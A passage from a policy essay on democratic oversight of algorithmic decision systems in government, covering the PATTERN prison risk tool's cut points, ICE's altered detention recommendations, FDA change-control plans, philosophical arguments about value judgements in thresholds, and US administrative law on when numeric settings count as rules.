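For the corrected model, PATTERN 1.3, the reviewers chose cut points that kept roughly the same share of prisoners at each risk level. The low-risk band ended at 32 points for men and 34 for women. In April 2022 the attorney general raised these limits to 39 and 38. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) estimated the effect of this change using data on people released in the 2016 and 2017 fiscal years.

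| Share rated minimum or low risk | Previous cut points | New cut points |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 44.0% | 55.2% |
| White men | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| Black men | 31.7% | 43.1% |
| Hispanic men | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Native American men | 21.7% | 33.8% |
| All women | 78.3% | 83.2% |

The new cut points moved about 7,800 of the nearly 70,000 men in the data into the lower-risk group. The department said it wanted to let more people earn credits and to reduce racial disparities while protecting the public. White men had been 1.76 times as likely as Black men to be in the lower-risk group, and the change reduced that ratio to 1.51. (The department printed 1.42, which does not match its own percentages.) But the gap between the shares of White and Black men in that group narrowed only from 24.0 to 22.1 percentage points, because the change helped White men too.

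On public safety, the department pointed out that men in the enlarged group had an average reoffending rate of 28.1 per cent, but that average includes the men who were already in the group. The published rates for each risk level imply that about half of the men whom the change added were rearrested or returned to prison. The department did not state this higher rate, though accepting it may well be reasonable to give more prisoners a reason to take part in programmes. The department did not change the cut points for violent reoffending, and a prisoner whose violent score is medium or high stays in the higher-risk group whatever his general score.

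The reasons for the earlier cut points were less clear. The department had described them as multiples of the average reoffending rate, but the reviewers noticed that the multiples changed between versions while the share of prisoners at each level stayed about the same. They inferred that the shares had determined the multiples, the reverse of the official explanation.

Anyone can now look up the thresholds in the Federal Bureau of Prisons' one-page *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3*. The public also has reasons for them, and outsiders influenced which facts the tool uses. But the attorney general decided where the line between low and medium risk should fall.

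The reviews also found drift. Although the cut points did not change, the share of men in the lower-risk group fell from 55.2 per cent of those released in 2016 and 2017 to 52.0 per cent of those released in 2019, according to figures in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). The tool still ranked prisoners about as accurately as before, but it continued to overpredict general reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners, who reoffended less often than White prisoners with the same score. For Black men, this error grew from an undetectable level among those released in 2014 and 2015 to 3 per cent among those released in 2017.

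The bureau is working with the University of California, Berkeley, to find out whether it can use a different proxy, counting reconvictions instead of rearrests, which might remove some of the racial difference. The 2024 review gave no date for this. GAO's *Federal Prisons*, published in January 2026, still lists PATTERN 1.3 as the latest version. A separate duty to report to Congress each year expired in 2025. The department had announced and explained the new cut points in one of those reports.

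### The detention tool that could not recommend release

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests people for deportation, changed its own risk tool far less openly. After an arrest, an ICE officer often has to decide whether to hold the person until an immigration hearing. Since 2013, officers have used the Risk Classification Assessment, a program that applies scoring rules to estimate whether the person will abscond or endanger the public. It originally recommended release, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor.

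On 5 June 2017 ICE removed release from the list of options the program could recommend. It also altered the program to refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, according to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a study of the change. The program then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Detainees' lawyers alleged that ICE had already removed the bond option in 2015, but an ICE spokesman later said the program could still make recommendations about bond.

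This change to the rules of use did not require ICE to alter anybody's risk score. The program could rate a person as low risk on both counts and still be unable to recommend release. An auditor who tested only how well the scores predicted absconding would have missed the change.

The public learned of the change gradually. In 2018 a spokesman confirmed to Reuters that ICE had removed the release option the year before, as the ABA Journal reported. That July the New York Civil Liberties Union requested records about the change. ICE refused, and the group had to sue to get the data, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. The scoring method became public only when Evans and Koulish published it in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). They were the first researchers to obtain the algorithm, and they concluded that political preferences drove its recommendations more than risk did.

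The data covered ICE's New York office. Before the change, officers there detained without bond 53 per cent of the people the program rated low on both risks. Afterwards they detained 96 per cent.

Two groups of lawyers sued on behalf of detainees in February 2020. ICE replied that its officers still considered each case individually and had no policy of refusing release. In *Velesaca v. Decker*, Judge Hellerstein (2020) wrote that the agency "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". He found that the detainees would probably prove that such a policy existed, and ICE had not argued that the law would allow one. He explained that an agency may change its policy, but it has to give reasons and cannot do so silently. He barred the New York office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017.

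The judge relied mainly on the detention figures, and his order did not mention the software. The figures cannot separate the program's effect from that of any instructions to staff, since both seem to have changed at about the same time. That December the detainees' lawyers complained in a motion that ICE was still using the altered program (NYCLU, 2020).

The case ended in a settlement that gives everyone ICE arrests the right to a fair assessment for release, according to Bronx Times' *Bronx Defenders secure settlement with ICE to end its secret practice*. Its effect may not have lasted. In 2025, lawyers told the court that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025).

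### When the law changes and the software does not

An agency can also go wrong by failing to update its system when the law changes. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who do not meet the conditions of their income support, sometimes by cancelling their payments. After Parliament amended the law on cancellations, the employment department and Services Australia, which pays benefits, did not make sure that their computer systems complied with it.

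The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, found that the resulting cancellations were unlawful, according to a summary by Austaxpolicy, a policy blog. Policy staff had not consulted operational staff or Services Australia enough while drafting the amendment. The agencies' quality checks missed the unlawful cancellations. A check that compares decisions with a program's specification will pass unlawful decisions if the specification is out of date. The agencies also took a long time to pause all cancellations after they identified the problem.

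According to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it in the Ombudsman's second report. Elected representatives had already authorised the new rule, but it was still not applied to the people it covered. Reviewing only proposed updates would not have helped, because nobody proposed one, so a change in the law has to trigger a review as well.

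### Approving changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, normally requires a new submission when a manufacturer wants to modify a device significantly. This is a heavy burden for software that its developers retrain often. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* describes an alternative, the "predetermined change control plan", which lets the FDA authorise updates before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024.

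A manufacturer submits its predetermined change control plan for an AI-enabled medical device with its application to sell the device. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software* lists the plan's three parts: the modifications the manufacturer intends to make, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts changes planned in advance from its rule on "substantial modification".

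Suppose a company makes a program that looks for strokes on brain scans. The plan might let the company retrain it on images from a new make of scanner, provided the new version finds at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. If the new version finds only 93 per cent, the company cannot release it under the plan. Teaching the program to look for tumours would be outside the plan and require a new review.

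A public agency could use the same device. The benefits office's plan might look like this:

| Change | Approved in advance? |
|---|---|
| Retrain each year, using a random sample of files | Yes, if at least 30 per cent of flagged files still contain an overpayment and no group's false-positive rate rises |
| Move the threshold to keep the agreed balance of four needless investigations to one missed overpayment | Yes, with public notice |
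| Change that balance | No |
| Install a supplier's new language model | Yes, if it gives the agreed answer for 95 per cent of the test letters |
| Predict a different target variable | No |
| Take away the investigators' override | No |

Under this plan, staff could respond to the delivery workers' inflated scores without asking anyone, but they would need fresh approval for a change like the attorney general's new cut points or the removal of ICE's release option.

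The plan needs a condition about accuracy for particular groups as well as one about overall accuracy. PATTERN continued to rank prisoners well while its overprediction for Black men grew, so testing only overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Santoro suggests further conditions, such as a mandatory review when performance declines and an automatic pause when results leave the expected range.

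But the FDA is an outside body that can keep a product off the market. If the benefits office approved its own plan, it would be giving itself permission, so a legislative committee or a regulator would have to approve it instead. Their task would be harder than the FDA's in one respect, because almost everyone wants a stroke detector to miss fewer strokes, but people disagree about how many innocent claimants an office should investigate to find one more overpayment. The approving body would have to settle that question before it could write the conditions.

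### Whether review leaves known faults in place

Agencies may object that a faulty system goes on harming people while officials wait for permission to fix it. The case of PATTERN partly supports this objection. The reviewers reported the wrong weights in January 2021. The department decided that before changing them it would consult its expert committee and other interested groups, and have the attorney general approve a new version. The corrected weights came into use in May 2022, 16 months after the reviewers reported the error. Meanwhile, some prisoners stayed in a higher risk group than they should have.

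Approval accounts for only part of that delay, since staff also had to rebuild the data and refit the model. The harm was probably smaller than the number of misclassified prisoners suggests, because the pandemic had cut back prison programmes and the final rule on time credits did not appear until January 2022. More importantly, the compulsory review found the errors, which had been in the tool since its launch. The Australian agencies were slow to stop the cancellations even though they had no such review to wait for.

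While the new weights went through approval, the bureau corrected the scoring sheets and reassessed 1,745 people whose risk levels the errors had affected. Other agencies could also treat corrections and policy changes separately. Staff would immediately correct any mistake that made the system depart from the approved policy and publish the correction afterwards, but would wait for review before changing the policy itself.

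Some corrections are partly technical repairs and partly policy choices. The new PATTERN weights followed the approved method, so they might count as a simple repair. But they also moved 2,337 men into a higher risk group, which could prevent them from getting an early release they had been working towards. Whether those men should keep their old rating is a policy choice, and a statistician has no special authority to make it.

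An agency can also pause a faulty system while it waits, if there is a safe way to manage without it. If it stops cancelling benefits, job seekers keep their income while officials sort out the law. Pausing PATTERN would be harder on prisoners, because the law requires a minimum or low risk rating for most early transfers, and without the tool nobody could get that rating.

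## The argument for democratic scrutiny and the objections to it

Police chiefs, tax officials and an attorney general made many of the choices described so far, and none of them had to put the choice to a legislature first. The argument that such choices need democratic scrutiny has four premises:

1. Objectives, proxies and thresholds express value judgements that data cannot settle.
2. In public programmes, these choices bind people as rules do.
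3. Rules that bind people need public authorisation and public reasons.
4. Reviewing individual decisions cannot replace scrutiny of the design.

The conclusion needs all four, and some of them are true only in part.

### What data can and cannot settle

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether evidence alone can determine which hypotheses to accept. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) starts from the premise that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Most people would want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of such mistakes inductive risk.

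The benefits office faces the same problem, because its data cannot show whether finding one more overpayment justifies four needless investigations.

Rudner's argument conflicts with the view that only epistemic values (those that concern knowledge itself, such as accuracy) belong in science. Heather Douglas took up inductive risk again in 2000 and also rejected that view. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the view seems to have become less common since.

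The best-known reply is that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives the example of a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test. The result might make people confident enough to give the vaccine to monkeys but not to children. The scientist cannot tell from the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" how the vaccine will be used, so she cannot know how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey concludes that she should state how probable the hypothesis is and neither accept nor reject it.

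This reply has considerable merit, but it doesn't remove the value judgement. If the data scientist reports only that a file has a 20 per cent chance of containing an overpayment, a manager still has to decide whether to open it. Jeffrey's division of labour even supports the case for scrutiny, because it identifies a point at which somebody other than the data scientist can take over the judgement.

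Rudner had anticipated the reply. He wrote that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which again requires deciding whether the evidence is good enough. This seems weaker than his main argument, since the data scientist can also report how uncertain her estimate is. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics have found real faults in Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. Allegheny County's tool, for example, shows screeners a score such as 18 out of 20 instead of a probability, and somebody decided how to convert probabilities into scores.

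The reply hardly works for the proxy, because nobody can report a probability before choosing which outcome to predict, such as a child's removal from home or an injury. Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that people who hope to keep values out of machine learning look for them in the data and in the final decision, and miss the design choices in between. Biddle (2020) examines value judgements of this kind in tools that predict reoffending in *On Predicting Recidivism*.

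Not every design choice is a hidden policy decision, though. In *Values in machine learning*, Sterkenburg (2025) thinks some philosophers infer too quickly from the fact that data never determine a single model that social values must decide between models. Designers often have reasons that concern only how well a program learns. But he finds that putting those reasons into practice brings in other values too, so he accepts the conclusion while rejecting some of the arguments for it.

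Inductive risk also affects the decision to use a predictive tool at all. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a research competition in which models predicted people's life outcomes only weakly. If researchers wrongly conclude from this that such outcomes are unpredictable, agencies may give up tools that would have made their help more effective. If researchers wrongly conclude that the outcomes are predictable, agencies may waste public money and harm the people they meant to help.

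An agency could accept all of this and still object that most voters don't understand statistics. *The urban right to AI* (2026) replies that residents need power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and that experts can set the technical parameters within those limits. That seems right for a threshold, because anyone can have an opinion on whether finding one more overpayment justifies four needless investigations. The reply is harder to apply to a proxy, because a citizen has to understand why past findings exaggerate the risk from casual workers before she can object to using those findings.

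Experts also decide which options the public sees. If the office offers a choice between thresholds of 20 and 60 per cent, few people will think to ask whether a better model would make both errors rarer. The expertise objection is therefore a reason to give legislators and claimants their own technical advisers, but it doesn't show that the agency's experts should decide how much an error matters.

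### When a setting works like a rule

A legislature would debate and vote on a law requiring the benefits office to investigate every claimant whose estimated chance of overpayment was at least 20 per cent. The office can treat the same claimants in the same way by entering that threshold in its software.

The Knight Institute essay *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* defines an AI system in civic use as public policy built into a learning tool and placed in a particular institution. For example, a program that selects teachers might have a policy of keeping false positives low while tolerating more false negatives. The essay recommends that regulators focus mainly on such policies and less on whether a system has violated someone's rights.

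The effects of automated decisions can be as large as those of any regulation. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a vendor began using a proprietary algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home.

In other settings, scores bind people less. A score that only picks files for investigation doesn't change anyone's legal entitlements. An official could fairly compare it to a police chief's decision to patrol one street more than another, which nobody expects a legislature to approve. Where staff are free to ignore a score, it may be closer to advice than a rule.

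But advice can influence decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by Ben Green, cites experiments with simulated court decisions in which judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after they saw a risk score. An agency can measure how closely its staff follow the software. If investigators open 95 of every 100 flagged files and almost none of the others, the threshold is in practice a rule, however the staff manual describes it. The premise therefore holds more fully for some systems than for others, and the case for scrutiny should be stronger where it does.

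### The officials whom the software replaces

A defender of the software can point out that officials always had thresholds, but unwritten ones. Suppose that before the office bought its model, half the investigators opened any file that they judged to be a one-in-five risk and the other half closed it. They would have opened 350 of the 700 files in that group and investigated 280 people who had been paid correctly. Whether a correctly paid claimant was investigated depended on who received her file, and no legislature had approved the investigators' thresholds.

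Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can make predictions relevant to policy more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do. He also cites studies in which American judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about White defendants with the same risk score.

One good reply is that replacing many private habits with one number makes the policy visible, so people can argue about it for the first time. Another is that a mistake in that number affects everyone. An unusually suspicious investigator burdens only the claimants whose files she handles, but at a threshold of 20 per cent the software opens all 700 files and troubles 560 people.

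This objection is partly right, because neither reply justifies the old arrangement. If the office needs public approval for software but not for its investigators' habits, it has a reason to keep the habits even when they do more harm. Whoever reviews a threshold should therefore see figures for what staff did before, and written guidance that tells staff when to act should face the same scrutiny as code that does so.

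### Why binding rules need authorisation and reasons

People who value democracy only for its results will want to know whether scrutiny leads to better systems. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, object that this view leaves democracy "up for debate", since a board of experts might get better results. Holm, a philosopher they discuss, thinks accuracy and fairness fully account for the legitimacy of an algorithm that decides medical referrals. A patient who mainly wants to see the right specialist might well agree.

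The opposite view is that self-government matters even when someone else would govern better. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a company whose chief executive is a more sensitive social thinker than anyone in government. She makes her company's software follow sounder principles than the ones officials asked for. The officials don't understand how the software works, but the community is better off with it. Someone who cares only about results would have no objection, but if self-government is valuable for its own sake, something important is missing, because nobody who answers to the public can explain the decisions.

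Wielinga and Buijsman base their own case on how people should treat one another. They use the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of domination, which occurs when some people set the conditions under which others act and those others have no say in return. They also offer evidence that people care about having a say. In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer, but letting groups discuss and change the result did, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing.

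This evidence is suggestive at best. Wielinga and Buijsman note that the participants may have discovered that the algorithm's division was already the best available. People can also feel that they were treated fairly when they were not.

The two views usually lead to the same recommendation. Outsiders found the faults in the hospital's cost proxy and in the weights of the prison score, which is a reason for scrutiny on either view. The views differ when scrutiny is slow or expensive and finds few faults, because the case for it then depends on whether self-government is worth the delay and expense. Somebody who thinks it isn't can still accept the premise for many programmes, but will need evidence that scrutiny has improved systems like the one in question.

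### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes the most developed criticism of this part of the argument. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he gives five reasons to oppose calls for more people to take a direct part in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment.

He argues first that AI creates no new demand for legitimacy because, as Wielinga and Buijsman explain his reasoning, it always works inside an institution that already has the relevant powers. They answer with research on Dutch municipalities, where civil servants often adopted algorithms on their own authority and no elected body had made a policy choice about them. It is a stretch to say that voters who gave a government a mandate to run a benefits system also authorised a threshold no politician had heard of.

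Himmelreich also considers democratisation redundant, because it overlaps with existing structures of government. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that in principle no further decision is necessary if a democratically legitimate law specifically allows or forbids something. But most laws leave a great deal open. They point out that a law requiring watermarks on AI-written text would not amount to a democratic decision that companies may replace their translators. A duty to pay every claimant correctly likewise leaves open the choice between 20 and 60 per cent.

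His objection about resources is harder to answer. Participation takes time, money and connections, and the people these systems affect most have the least of all three. *The urban right to AI* argues that cities already pay for consultation about physical infrastructure and could do the same for high-impact AI, spending more where the risks are greater. Wielinga and Buijsman would pay participants to help govern systems, which takes less work than designing them. Someone else will still have to speak for those who cannot take part. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that many people on unemployment benefits cannot work and so may be unable to do this work either.

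Himmelreich's other two objections are that democratisation is morally short-sighted and creates moral problems of its own, and that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt it. A public vote does not necessarily make a discriminatory hiring tool fair. Wielinga and Buijsman expect effective representation of oppressed groups to help, but accept that there may be better ways to fix such tools.

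Himmelreich instead wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, which is close to what democratic scrutiny means here. A legislative committee could require the benefits office to justify its threshold, and then approve or reject it, without asking thousands of claimants to attend workshops. His best arguments therefore count against mass participation much more than against oversight by elected representatives. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, go further and call eight common sceptical arguments misconceptions, although they accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

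### When the majority accepts the errors

Suppose that casual workers make up a fifth of the office's 10,000 claimants but face 500 of the 680 needless investigations. One casual worker in four would then be needlessly investigated, compared with about one in 44 of the other claimants. Most voters are neither casual workers nor claimants, and they might weigh these figures against the money recovered and vote for an even lower threshold.

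Democratic processes can fail to protect minorities. Katyal traces the American legal response to a footnote in a 1938 case, where the Supreme Court said that courts should look harder at laws aimed at "discrete and insular minorities". The legal scholar John Hart Ely later developed this into a theory of when judges should step in to protect a group that the political process has failed. Katyal wants a similar layer of judicial or quasi-judicial review for AI, which could recommend against metrics that reflect unequal opportunity. Wielinga and Buijsman also doubt that majority voting would be enough, and want affected groups to have representatives whose views receive real weight.

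Keeping the threshold away from voters would not protect casual workers. The racial gap in American tax audits arose without any public vote on which errors the software should look for, and it was researchers who measured it. Officials answer to the same majority as legislators, and those who work unseen have less reason to worry about a minority's objections. But publicity alone may not help people whom the majority is content to burden. Legislators should therefore be able to choose a threshold only within bounds that a court or regulator can enforce, such as a maximum gap in false-positive rates.

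### People who learn the threshold

When an agency gives the public its reasons, people who want to cheat learn them too. Suppose the office uses a fixed formula that gives two points for a change of address and three for irregular earnings, and investigates anyone with five. A dishonest claimant with irregular earnings who knows this can delay reporting his new address and stay at three.

Knowing only that the threshold was five would not have helped him, because he also needed to know what earned points and which of those facts he could hide. The office could therefore publish its objective, its threshold and its error rates while keeping the formula secret. If the office used a learned model with hundreds of inputs, the threshold alone would help a claimant even less.

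The danger is greater when the threshold applies directly to a number that people report themselves. If an agency announced that it checked only expense claims above 500 euros, it could expect a lot of claims for 499. Checking a random one in twenty of the smaller claims would deter some of this, but it would cost money. Without such checks, the agency has a good reason to keep the limit secret from the general public, but not from a committee that could examine it in private. Loi and Spielkamp distinguish accountability through public transparency from accountability through auditors who see the system on the public's behalf, and argue that both can make an administration answerable.

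An agency that relies on this objection should be able to say which fact a person could change, and how easily.

### Why checking individual cases is not enough

Governments often respond to concerns about automated decisions by promising that a human will make the final decision. Green collected 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of this kind. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials must have discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

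He found little evidence that any of these approaches works. A rule against solely automated decisions doesn't apply once an official signs the form, even if she approves everything. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London thought live facial recognition matches were right three times as often as they actually were, and judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. Even "meaningful" review can fail, because explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

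Green explains part of the difficulty with an old observation about automation. An agency typically adopts a system because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to notice when it is wrong. Noticing errors can be harder than making the prediction themselves. Some designs help, such as asking an official for a preliminary judgement before showing them the score.

Later evidence is more favorable to human staff than Green's survey. In Allegheny County, the racial gap in investigations narrowed after screeners began to use the score, and an earlier study, which Green mentions, found that they often resisted scores that were wrong. But the premise doesn't depend on how good reviewers are, because even a perfect investigator sees only the files that the software has flagged. Green makes the related point that if a system is unjust even when it is accurate, good case-by-case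 review makes it look safer, so critics find it harder to argue that the agency should not use it at all.

Human oversight can also shift blame onto the staff who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the officers. This made the people who had chosen to use the system less likely to have to defend their choice.

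### Two proposals for scrutinising the design

Green would make an agency justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it. The agency would have to show that the use crosses no "red line", such as a ban on police facial recognition. It would then have to consider how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision requires a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, officials should decide alone. If it requires little and the algorithm is reliable, software can do most of the work. In mixed cases, officials should decide alone unless research shows that they do better with the software. Laboratory experiments would test this, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the system.

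At the benefits office, choosing which files to open is largely prediction, so a reliable model could do most of it. The model should probably have little part in deciding whether a claimant's late paperwork was an honest mistake, because that requires judgement.

Green models public approval of the agency's written justification on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under the ordinance, city departments can use surveillance technology only if the council gives permission after a public meeting about a published report.

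A body that approves a system as a whole might not decide its settings. A council could approve a fraud model, for example, without learning its threshold, unless the report had to state it. Green's evidence also concerns officials who review single cases, so it can't show that councillors would review designs any better. He admits that getting strong public participation in such decisions is still an open problem.

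Santoro would instead build limits into the system and the contract for it. He proposes four kinds of "guardrails", covering what the system may optimise, what data it may use, when it may act without a person, and when somebody must review or stop it. For example, a city might let traffic software pursue efficiency only as long as no neighbourhood does systematically worse. Legislatures and regulators would set the basic constraints, city leaders and agencies would turn them into detailed policies, and a vendor would have to show how its product met them before it won the contract.

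This suits systems that keep changing better than a single vote before launch, because the limits still apply after every update. It also puts pressure on vendors when they most want to please the agency. But under Santoro's division of labour, a particular threshold would probably count as a detailed policy, so an agency could still set it without a public decision. The two proposals would work better together, with an elected body approving the limits and the main settings, and the contract requiring the vendor to keep to them.

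### Which choices are worth a hearing

The remaining practical difficulty is the number of choices. Suppose an agency runs 40 systems and records 30 design choices for each. A committee that met for four hours a week and spent one hour on each choice would need 300 weeks, or almost six years, to review them all, and by then the agency would have changed many of them.

So the committee needs a test of materiality, a way to pick out the choices that matter enough. A choice deserves public scrutiny if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

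- Would a realistic alternative change how the system treats many people, treat a few people much worse or better, or move a burden from one group to another?
- Would competent people who agreed on the facts still disagree about the choice because they value the outcomes differently?
- Has the legislature left the choice open?

The questions have clear answers for a threshold, a proxy and a random seed. A random seed is a software setting, a number that determines which random values a program uses while it trains a model. The seed's effect on the benefits office is invented.

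| | Line between low and medium risk in PATTERN, the prison score | Cost as a proxy for need in the hospital software | Random seed in the benefits office's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the alternative | Moved about 7,800 of nearly 70,000 men | Predicting illness instead raised the Black share of selected patients from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent | Swaps 40 of the 1,000 flagged files for 40 others, with no pattern |
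| Would values divide people? | Yes: earlier release against the risk of reoffending | Yes: treating illness against reducing costs | No: nobody has a reason to prefer one seed |
| Who made the choice? | The attorney general | The manufacturer and the hospital | A data scientist |
| Does it deserve scrutiny? | Yes | Yes | No, but the office should record it |

The answer for the seed could change if the data scientist trained 50 models with different seeds and kept the one that flagged the fewest casual workers. She would then be pursuing an objective of her own, and people would disagree about it. The 40 claimants whose investigation depends on the seed might also object that chance decided their cases. The office could meet that objection by averaging the scores of several models, a technical improvement hardly anyone would oppose.

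Settings that seem unimportant can turn out to matter. Allegheny County's use of juvenile probation records, for example, fell more heavily on Black households and added almost no accuracy. Nobody could have known this without training the model with and without those records. An agency therefore has to test the main alternatives before it can call a choice immaterial, and testing takes time and money even when the choice turns out not to matter.

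Somebody also has to decide how many people count as "many", which is another threshold and raises the same problem of values. A legislature could set it once for all systems, for example at 1 per cent of the people scored, with a lower figure for decisions about detention. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which concerns dangers from the most advanced AI models, warns that people have an incentive to produce artificially low estimates when a threshold feeds directly into important decisions. An agency that wanted to avoid a hearing would have the same incentive to find that only 0.9 per cent of claimants were affected. An outside auditor should check the estimate, at least for a sample of the choices that the agency calls immaterial.

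The test reduces the problem of numbers but does not remove it. Several choices that each affect too few people to count under the test may still matter a good deal together, so the auditor should sometimes compare the whole system with the version the public approved.

### Lenders, employers and insurers

Private companies use the same kinds of software and make the same kinds of value judgement. A lender that earns 100 euros on a loan that is repaid and loses 900 on one that isn't will refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 10 per cent. Suppose refusal also costs a reliable applicant 300 euros, perhaps because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. Counting her loss raises the threshold to 400 / (400 + 900), or about 31 per cent. Counting the harm that default does to borrowers would lower it again. A lender has no commercial reason to make either adjustment, and would on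 average lose money by lending to customers whose chance of default is between 10 and 31 per cent.

It is less clear that the lender's threshold binds anyone, because an applicant refused by one bank can try another, whereas a claimant has only one benefits office. Being able to try another bank helps less if the banks all buy the same score. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10 per cent of reliable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse one reliable applicant in 100,000. If they use the same software and threshold, all five will refuse the same one in ten.

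An employer may also look for whatever qualities it likes within the law and doesn't have to justify its hiring to voters, whereas a public agency acts in the name of citizens and with their money. If a legislature had to approve every employer's cut-off for job applicants, it would take over a large part of running the business.

Wielinga and Buijsman nevertheless include recruitment and credit scoring among the systems that can stop people from determining their own actions. Katyal notes that private companies can often avoid duties that the constitution and statutes place on government. The Knight Institute essay raises the concern that without workable public regulation, companies will end up governing such systems through bodies of their own, like the panel sometimes called Facebook's "Supreme Court".

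The argument therefore applies to private companies in a weaker form. Legislatures can limit what lenders, employers and insurers optimise and which errors they impose on whom, and can require them to show a regulator that they comply. Approval of particular settings makes sense mainly where people cannot realistically go elsewhere. Motor insurance is a plausible case in countries where the law requires drivers to buy it, especially if most insurers use the same score. A company that runs part of a public programme, like the vendor in West Virginia, should face the same scrutiny as the agency that hired it, because the people whose care it cuts have no other provider.

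## What the law makes public at each stage

A legislator has to know that a threshold exists before she can ask whether it deserves a hearing. Laws in the United States, the European Union and Britain already make agencies disclose a good deal about automated decisions, but much of this information goes only to a regulator, or to one person about her own case after the decision.

### When a number counts as a rule

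Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US federal agency that wants to bind the public with a new rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, and explain the final version. People can then challenge the rule in court. If the benefits office had to follow this procedure for its threshold, claimants would learn the figure and the reasons for it before the office acted on it. But the Act exempts general statements of policy and rules about an agency's internal procedure, so the office's lawyers would first ask whether a threshold is a rule at all.

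Courts answered similar questions long before agencies used AI. Patrick Hoctor kept lions and tigers in Indiana behind a six-foot fence. A regulation required enclosures to be strong enough for the animals, and the Department of Agriculture interpreted this in an internal memo as requiring a fence at least eight feet high. In Hoctor v. USDA (1996), a federal appeals court held that the department could not get eight feet from the regulation by interpretation, because a slightly different height would fit the wording just as well, and that it should have asked for comments first. The department later asked for comments and adopted the eight-foot minimum.

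Scoring systems can also count as rules that require public comment. In 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington required public comment on the parole board's guidelines, which included a table that used a prisoner's score and the severity of the offence to set a range of months to serve. In 1987 it reached the same conclusion about the FDA's limit on aflatoxin (a mould poison) in corn, because the agency treated the limit as binding. The FDA afterwards described such limits as guidance that did not bind it, and an agency could try to describe its risk score the same way.

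Later in 1987 the same court let the health department tell its reviewers which hospital cases to check, and how many, without first seeking public comment. Those instructions directed the reviewers' work and left the hospitals' duties unchanged. Under these precedents, a formula that sets what somebody receives probably needs public comment, while one that only selects people for inspection probably doesn't. The benefits office's threshold would fall into the second group. So would the IRS's choice of which errors to look for, even though a different choice would have reversed the racial gap in audits of EITC claimants.

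The Act also exempts matters relating to benefits and contracts. The federal health department promised in 1971 not to use this exemption, but withdrew the promise in 2025. Other statutes still require public comment for some of its programmes.

In The Regulatory Review, Jacobs and Mulligan recommend using the case law on formulas and numerical cut-offs to decide which settings need public input. That case law is a good guide for settings that determine eligibility, but a much weaker one for settings that select cases. They also describe how software could affect rulemaking itself. If an agency uses a program to sort public comments by relevance, whoever defined "relevance" influences which objections officials read.

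### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Medicaid in Arkansas pays for carers to visit disabled and elderly people who might otherwise have to live in a nursing home. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used her judgement to recommend a number of hours. The state's Department of Human Services then adopted a fixed formula called Resource Utilization Groups. The nurse now entered answers to a long questionnaire, and a program assigned the person to a group. The formula sorts people by how their needs compare, so officials still had to decide how many hours of care each group would get.

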